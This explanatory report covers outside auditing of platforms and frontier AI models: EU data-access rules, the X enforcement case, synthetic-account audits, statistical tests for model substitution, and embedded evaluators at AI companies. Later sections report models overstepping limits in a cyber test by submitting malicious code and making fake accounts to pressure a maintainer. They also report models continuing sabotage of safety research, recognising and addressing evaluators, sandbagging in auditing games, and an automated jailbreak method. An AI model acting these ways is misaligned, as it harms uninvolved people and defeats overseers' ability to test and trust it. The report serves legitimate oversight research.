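According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers on either route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They may request only the data they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include discrimination and harm to elections, minors or consumers. Most audits of feeds, ads and prices could qualify as studies of these risks, although Meta's tests of its rivals would not meet the independence requirement. Applicants for vetted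 status must also publish their results free of charge.

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for non-public data if they meet the conditions and study risks inside the EU, according to Tech Policy Press's *Time to Deliver*.

The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on requests for non-public data. It has 80 working days (about four months), which it can extend, to send the platform a formal request or tell the researcher why it won't. After receiving a request, the platform can ask for changes, for instance because it doesn't have the data. Commercial secrecy may lead to stricter conditions on how researchers see the data, but it is not an automatic reason to refuse access.

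Regulators had received 49 applications through the vetted route by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after it opened, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A team that wants data about an election therefore has to apply well before the campaign begins.

### The case against X

The route to public data had been open for longer, but X had let hardly anyone use it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The decision became public the following month, when Republicans on a US House committee released a partly redacted copy.

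Marsh and Seiling summarise the Commission's findings on X. For the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7 per cent. Three employees worked on applications part-time. X rejected researchers for being outside the EU or for studying how people misused X rather than how X itself worked, and the Commission found neither reason valid. The access X did offer was equivalent to a package it sold for $5,000 a month, which undermines any claim that the data was too sensitive to share.

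The Commission also held that X's contractual ban on scraping was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12" because it forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves. These researchers don't have to ask X first, since waiting for permission could cause the undue delay that the DSA prohibits. If X blocks them, however, they have to contact it and show that they qualify.

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to scrape it. It has six months to make these changes, after which an outside auditor will check them. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because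 of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission responded by clarifying what X has to do.

In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out that X has promised to stop treating scraping by eligible researchers as a breach of contract, but has not promised to remove the technical barriers that can block their software. They also worry that the audit will check whether X has an application form and a fee waiver, but not whether researchers get the data that users see.

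The promises may not last either, because X has challenged the Commission's decision in court. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies* that a successful appeal could change the obligations researchers rely on. He also describes a public tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had received direct access. The tracker includes only applications that researchers chose to share, and those with a complaint may be more likely to share theirs, but the result is consistent with the Commission's findings.

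Researchers can also sue for access. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, asked X for public data to study the 2026 Hungarian election, and X refused. On 17 February 2026, an appeals court in Berlin ordered X to provide the data without quotas until the end of June. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain that the court treated Article 40(12) as a right researchers can personally enforce in their own country. Otherwise they would usually have to sue in Ireland, where many platforms have their European base and litigation is expensive. All three work for the organisations that brought the case, and they acknowledge that other German courts could disagree. The organisations had lost an earlier case, about data on a German election, because they waited too long to sue.

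### Do these rights cover synthetic accounts?

The Commission's objections to X concerned scraping, but a randomized audit usually also requires the auditor to create accounts with invented ages, names or locations. A platform can forbid false details separately from scraping, so X could drop its ban on scraping and still close every account with a false birth date. Neither the Commission's decision nor the Berlin ruling appears to have settled whether Article 40(12) overrides a ban on false accounts.

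The DSA also doesn't define "publicly accessible", which makes it unclear whether Article 40(12) covers feed audits. These audits measure which posts a platform selects for a synthetic account and in what order. The posts may all be public, but the selection isn't, because no other account receives the same posts in the same order. If Article 40(12) covers only individual posts, auditors have a right to access those posts but not to see which ones the algorithm selected or how it ordered them.

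Bekavac and Palmieri argue for a broad definition of public data that includes everything a platform recommends to its users and the data it sends to their devices. In their view, synthetic accounts can operate within Article 40(12) because they can collect public content without accessing anyone's private data. This reading fits the law's purpose, since researchers can hardly study a recommendation system's risks without seeing its recommendations. But Bekavac and Palmieri use the method themselves, and a court could accept their definition and still uphold a platform's ban on false identities.

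An eligible researcher in the EU therefore has strong grounds for scraping public posts and a plausible but untested case for creating synthetic accounts. Researchers who don't meet Article 40's conditions, such as journalists at commercial newspapers, may have neither.

Even a clear right might not be enough, because using it can expose the audit. If X blocks a synthetic account, the auditor can prove their eligibility and ask X to restore it, but X will then know whose account it is. Approving researchers' internet addresses in advance, as some have suggested, would have the same drawback. Exposure does little harm when the auditor only wants a copy of public posts, but matters much more when the auditor wants to know how the platform treats a user it believes is 16.

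### Which AI services does the DSA cover?

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Adding ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox brought the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

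ChatGPT qualified for the DSA's strictest duties because of its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations with ChatGPT never involve a web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled whether those duties also cover such conversations. They note that OpenAI has to assess risks from systems "related" to its search service, and that the chat function might count as one. If it doesn't, a researcher could use Article 40 to study which news sites ChatGPT cites, but perhaps not how it answers a teenager who asks about self-harm.

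It is also unclear what "publicly accessible" data would mean for a chatbot. ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, so there is no public collection of answers to copy. Researchers could argue that anyone can get such an answer by asking, but a platform could reply that the answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The vetted route may be more useful here, since OpenAI's records of real conversations could show how often a problem occurs, but those records would raise much greater privacy concerns than public posts do.

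An AI model can also fall under the DSA as part of a service already on the list. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission took this view in October 2025. The AI summaries in Google Search are an example. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether these summaries take readers away from news sites.

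Article 40 doesn't cover many of the systems that auditors test, including Claude and Character.AI, which the Commission hasn't designated, and most hiring software. A researcher who compares how a model scores résumés under the names Emily and Lakisha still depends on the developer's terms of service.

### What users see and what researchers can retrieve

Platforms usually provide public data through a research interface, which lets approved researchers search for posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these interfaces are. They ran one synthetic account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded everything each platform sent to the browser. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts through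 the official interfaces.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram figure is out of date. It is based on a rule under which Meta gave researchers full access only to posts by accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 per cent of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current minimum would exclude only 2.5 per cent of the same posts, though researchers could still miss others for different reasons. Bekavac and Palmieri repeated the 49 per cent figure in July 2026 without mentioning the change. The older result still shows how much a company can hide by choosing its own definition of public.

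Most of the posts missing from TikTok's interface had probably disappeared from TikTok itself. Searches through the interface began in March 2025 and failed to find about 25 per cent of the posts. By 4 March, 23 per cent were no longer public, because TikTok had removed them, their creators had deleted them or the accounts had become private. The interface may therefore have returned nearly everything that was still public.

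That is a serious gap even if TikTok hid nothing. Only 54 per cent of the political posts were still online on 4 March, compared with 79 per cent of the other posts. Some of the missing posts had more than a million views. A researcher who studied the election a few weeks later through the official interface would have underestimated how much political content people had seen, especially content that breaks TikTok's rules. A synthetic account avoids this problem because it saves each post as it appears.

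The missing data fields are harder to interpret, because Meta doesn't document them and Bekavac and Mayer had to guess from the names what they meant. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 fields to the browser and gave researchers 100. Many of the others may be of no scientific interest, but some have names suggesting that they record whether Meta had flagged a post as risky, restricted its sharing or detected that AI made it. Such fields would help an auditor explain why a post spread or didn't.

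The percentages describe only two feeds, from one account on each platform. Both accounts were located in Switzerland and focused mainly on politics. Deletions might be far less common in the feed of an account that followed cooking or football. The comparison didn't need random assignment, because the researchers looked up each post in both places.

Their method also broke the platforms' rules. TikTok requires researchers who use its interface to get TikTok data only through its official tools, and both companies restrict combining data from their official tools with data from elsewhere. Researchers who accept these terms may therefore be contractually barred from checking whether the official data is complete. The Commission's reasoning in the X case suggests that such terms are invalid for eligible researchers, but that decision covered only X. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily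 found that both TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

Even a perfect research interface couldn't replace a randomized audit. Researchers could use it to find out which posts exist and how many people saw them, but not whether an account with a stated age of 16 gets different posts from an otherwise identical account with a stated age of 30.

### Experiments with the platform's help

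Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to a platform's internal data, but the platform can object that the requested data doesn't exist. If TikTok has never run the experiment an auditor has in mind, the auditor probably can't use Article 40(4) to make TikTok run it.

In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who ran the paired job ads for Domino's and Instacart, propose a way for platforms to support such experiments without exposing their users. The auditor would submit content, such as a job ad, and the platform would run its relevance estimator, the software that predicts how interested each user will be. The platform would then report how the scores are distributed among groups such as men and women. The auditor wouldn't see any individual's score or the software itself.

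Totals can still reveal something about individuals, especially in small groups, so the platform would add random noise to satisfy a standard called differential privacy. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of the platform's data that differ only in one person's record. For every possible set of results O, the reporting method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. A reader of the report can therefore learn very little about that person.

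The noise makes the measurement less precise, so the auditor needs a larger sample. For the fairness measure they analysed, Imana and colleagues calculated that protecting privacy would typically require four times as many users, and at most 6.34 times as many. At four times the sample, a comparison that needed 1,560 people per group without noise would need 6,240, which a platform with hundreds of millions of users could easily supply.

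Under this design, the scores would describe real users with years of history rather than outsiders' week-old accounts. The auditor could also separate the platform's prediction from the effects of competing advertisers, which an auditor who buys ads can't do. But the platform would know about the audit, so the auditor would still need some covert accounts or purchased ads to check the reported scores.

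### Ethics

Auditors deceive the platform as part of the method, because a platform that knows about an audit can change its behaviour. The usual justification is that the public has an interest in knowing how the platform treats people and that no honest method would reveal it. This justifies deceiving a large company more convincingly than deceiving a person, and most audits affect some people too.

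Fictitious job applications take up recruiters' time, and a fake candidate could take a real one's place on a shortlist. In the November 2024 audit of X, synthetic accounts liked about 14,000 posts by other users. That is trivial on a platform of X's size, but a much larger audit could promote some posts at the expense of others. Auditors can avoid this by having accounts read posts without liking them. Tests that send a platform harmful material need more care because real people may see it, as happened with the scam-like ads that Jeff Horwitz bought to test Meta.

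Advertisers pay for ads that no human sees. The cost is usually small, as it was for the coaching ads in the Google experiment. Clicks can cost them far more than views, so an auditor should avoid clicking on ads unless the experiment requires it.

The plaintiffs in *Sandvig* planned to state in every fictitious profile and job posting that it wasn't real, so that nobody would waste time on it, and to keep the load on the websites' servers low. The labels needn't bias the comparison if every profile carries the same one, but they make the audit easier for the company to spot. Wilson also got approval from his university's ethics board. These boards protect people who take part in research, so a board may decide that an experiment on software needs no review. An auditor should still tell the board about the recruiters, advertisers and other users the experiment could affect.

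Synthetic accounts can also be the more ethical choice. An auditor can't use real children to test whether a chatbot sexualizes 12-year-olds. With synthetic accounts, the auditor also doesn't have to collect real users' private browsing records. But the posts in a synthetic account's feed come from real people, and some reveal those people's politics. Bekavac and Mayer therefore share their full dataset only with vetted researchers, which makes their results harder for others to check.

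## What can outside experiments contribute to the oversight of frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outside safety testers usually examine them at the developer's invitation. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These testers can assess only the version they receive. The public may get a different version, because a developer can compress a model to cut costs, add a filter or send some requests to a cheaper model. An auditor with an ordinary account can check for such changes without relying on the company.

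### Is it the same model?

Because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, one changed answer is little evidence of a changed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

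MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the service, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. A simple choice for k counts the positions where both answers have the same word. If the service runs the same model as the copy, its answers resemble the copy's answers as much as they resemble each other, so the result is zero.

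Suppose every answer is a single word, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers "red" 70 per cent of the time and "blue" 30 per cent, while the service gives each answer half of the time. Two answers from the copy match 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two answers from the service match 50 per cent of the time, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service equally often. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. To check whether chance could explain this value, the auditor uses a permutation test, which shuffles the "copy" and "service" labels among the answers.

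With one prompt, the auditor would need about 90 answers from each source for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. If the auditor used 25 prompts that all showed a difference this large, ten answers per prompt from each source would give roughly a 75 per cent chance of detecting it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin got a similar detection rate with real models. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across a range of changes to the model. They then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider may have fine-tuned the model or added a watermark, so the differences don't show that the 11 providers cheated.

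The test is much weaker against some money-saving substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on quantized models, which store their weights with less precision to save money. For the smaller model, the test detected the substitution less than 20 per cent of the time and usually only about 5 per cent, which is how often a test with a 5 per cent threshold would flag a model that hadn't changed. Differences in the software that runs a model also produced false positives, so an honest provider could fail the test.

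*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes only one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Sending each prompt only once makes the audit harder for a provider to spot.

*API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for differences among honest providers, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. Suppose 2 per cent of honest answers are that unlikely, compared with half of the answers from a cheaper substitute. An honest service would give about 6 such answers in 300 requests, while one that secretly used the substitute for a tenth of requests would give about 20. In tests on real services, the method met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest ones and detected 10 per cent substitution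 with a few hundred requests, which cost only cents.

These methods need a copy of the model, and outsiders don't have one for Claude or ChatGPT. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official service as the reference and checks whether resellers supply the same model. It tests facts near the limit of what a model can recall, where models differ. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a reseller, and raised no false alarms in 16 controls without a substitution. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 per cent. The method also can't show whether the official service supplies the model that safety testers examined.

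Testers could provide the missing reference by saving the evaluated model's answers to a private set of prompts. After the release, a separate auditor would send the same prompts to the product from ordinary accounts. As with canary queries, the company mustn't learn the prompts. The product's own instructions and filters would change many answers harmlessly, so the auditor should compare something that matters for safety, such as how often each complies with dangerous requests. If the evaluated model complied with 2 per cent and the product with 6 per cent, about 370 independent requests to each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

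### Models that recognise tests

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in public than in tests, because it can notice signs of testing and act more safely when it does. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than earlier models. But Argon also mentioned the possibility of a test much more often in its written reasoning. Asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". The more frequent mentions of testing made Apollo less confident that the model's behaviour had improved.

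The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) urged similar caution about its April 2026 tests, which placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 could be safer, it could have recognised more often that it was being tested, or both.

Testers can't easily hide the signs of a test. In another experiment that month, AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

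An auditor can measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by randomizing them. Each run uses the same task but is randomly assigned either an artificial version, with placeholder names and round numbers, or a realistic one, with plausible file histories and error messages. If the model misbehaves in 4 per cent of artificial runs and 10 per cent of realistic ones, about 280 runs of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would give weaker evidence, because the same feature of a run might prompt both the remark and the good behaviour.

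The 6-point difference is the effect of the cues. The effect of recognising a test is probably larger, since cues change the model's view in only some runs. If the model recognises a test in 60 per cent of artificial runs and 30 per cent of realistic ones, the estimated effect of recognition is:

(10% − 4%) ÷ (60% − 30%) = 20 percentage points

This assumes that realism affects behaviour only by making the model less likely to recognise a test, and that the auditor can tell when the model has recognised one. Both assumptions are doubtful, because realistic files may also make the task harder, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

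A security incident at AISI led to a real experiment of this kind. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

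AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation and varied what it told the model about the target. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models.

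There are two possible explanations for why the warning changed nothing. Mythos 5 may not have believed it, in which case the experiment didn't measure the effect of believing the warning, only of reading it. Or it may have believed the warning and attacked anyway. The model's answers to direct questions support the second explanation, though they need not match what it assumed in the middle of a task. Both explanations are worrying, since a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can hurt them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

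Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often mentioned being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Experiments that randomize how realistic the scenarios are could help settle this. If more realistic scenarios make the newer models mention tests less often and their attack rate stays low, training becomes the better explanation.

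A test run through an ordinary account is harder for a model to recognize as a test, because it reaches the model the same way a real user's request does. But its content can still reveal that it is a test, as the identical résumés did in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit.

### Where black-box access runs out

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders need much more than the ability to send prompts. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't easily predict how a system will behave on untested inputs, or examine its parts separately. They may also find failures without learning what causes them.

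Casper and colleagues favour white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal activity and retrain the model. They also favour what they call outside-the-box access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. In response to the objection about leaks, they point out that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a controlled interface.

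This argument is weakest when an auditor wants to establish how a system behaves on average. To check whether a chatbot protects teenagers, for example, an auditor would do better to compare accounts with different stated ages than to study the model's weights, because the chatbot's answers also depend on filters, stored memories and how the product uses a birth date.

Rare but severe failures are harder to rule out, since even millions of clean trials cover only the kinds of requests in the sample, and an attacker looks for harmful requests the sample missed. With white-box access, an auditor can search for a failure by calculating how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer. Black-box auditors can search too. In February 2026, AISI published boundary point jailbreaking, an automated attack that defeats the best-defended systems using only their responses. So black-box access can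 be enough to prove that a dangerous failure exists, but an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that none does.

Black-box evidence is weaker still for hidden capabilities. A model that can do something dangerous may fail to do it in a test, either because the tester asked in the wrong way or because the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A black-box test therefore sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI had one team train models to hide their abilities and another try to identify those models. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Access to a model's internals gives auditors more methods to try, but the second team couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models with that access either.

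Outsiders can't test unreleased models, because there is no public account to open. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this a main argument for working inside companies. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

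Outside groups don't need a developer's cooperation to test models that anyone can download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers.

An outsider with access only to the public product cannot test claims about how a company uses AI internally, such as whether its monitoring covers all of its AI agents or how staff respond to an alarm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks of internal AI use. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

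### Evaluators inside the companies

Before autumn 2026, even invited testers often had little time. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR such access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

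METR's first results came from the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Without this access, METR could still have tracked the public models' test scores, but it couldn't have estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research.

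METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is good evidence of independence, as is METR's refusal of payment, although Anthropic did let METR use its models for free.

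The redactions are a bigger concern. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR may disclose when redactions affect its conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgement of what it saw. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards on that basis. She considers talk of "auditing" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests.

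OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has four assessors, and OpenAI may redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

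The assessors' terms of access are narrower than what was promised. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

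| | What they can examine | Company's power over the report | Does the company know who is testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public data | Can redact sensitive findings, no veto | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Released and unreleased models, training data, flagged behaviour | Can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
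| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Can redact non-public information and bars results on internal-only models | Yes |
| Auditor with ordinary accounts | The public product | None | Not if the accounts stay covert |

Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how deeper access can reduce an auditor's independence. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce may study an internal-only model but can't publish its findings about that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but the public won't. However, Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment.

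A covert auditor needs nobody's approval and can publish every prompt and answer so that others can repeat the test. The company can still ban accounts or sue, but a safe harbour would limit both. However, a covert auditor could not have made METR's estimate or found a problem in a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

The two approaches would be more useful together. A covert auditor could run accounts that imitate a kind of misuse the company claims to detect, and leave a sealed list of them with an embedded evaluator. After the experiment, the evaluator would open the list and check the company's records to see how many of the accounts its monitoring had flagged, which the auditor couldn't learn from the public product. The company would have to agree in advance to the procedure and to the evaluator's use of its records, but it couldn't prepare for the test because it wouldn't know the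 date or the accounts.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The Act doesn't require them to hire outsiders. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use independent external evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release and not to sue those who test within the rules. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

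The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, under powers due to start in August 2026. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. But it has to send the company a request with its reasons and a deadline, so the company knows a test is coming.

EU law provides for unannounced testing elsewhere. A 2019 regulation on product safety checks lets national authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems and gives the AI Office the same powers over a system whose developer also built the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. On this reading, an official could open a ChatGPT account under another name to check whether the product breaks the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. But the power belongs to officials and doesn't protect a university team that does the same. It also applies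 to finished products, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. OpenAI will have to arrange one for ChatGPT's search service. Each company chooses its own auditor, who checks compliance with the DSA, not whether a model is dangerous.

American rules require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved in testing each new frontier model. A company that used none could comply by disclosing that. Nationally, according to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz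 reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of fulfilling that pledge.

A Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further than either. Proposed by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, it would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would bar developers from releasing one without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, the deep access that Casper and colleagues call for. The bill also requires "blind model evaluations" where feasible. That could mean hiding a model's identity from the testers, which would reduce their bias, or hiding the test from the developer, which would be closer to a covert audit.
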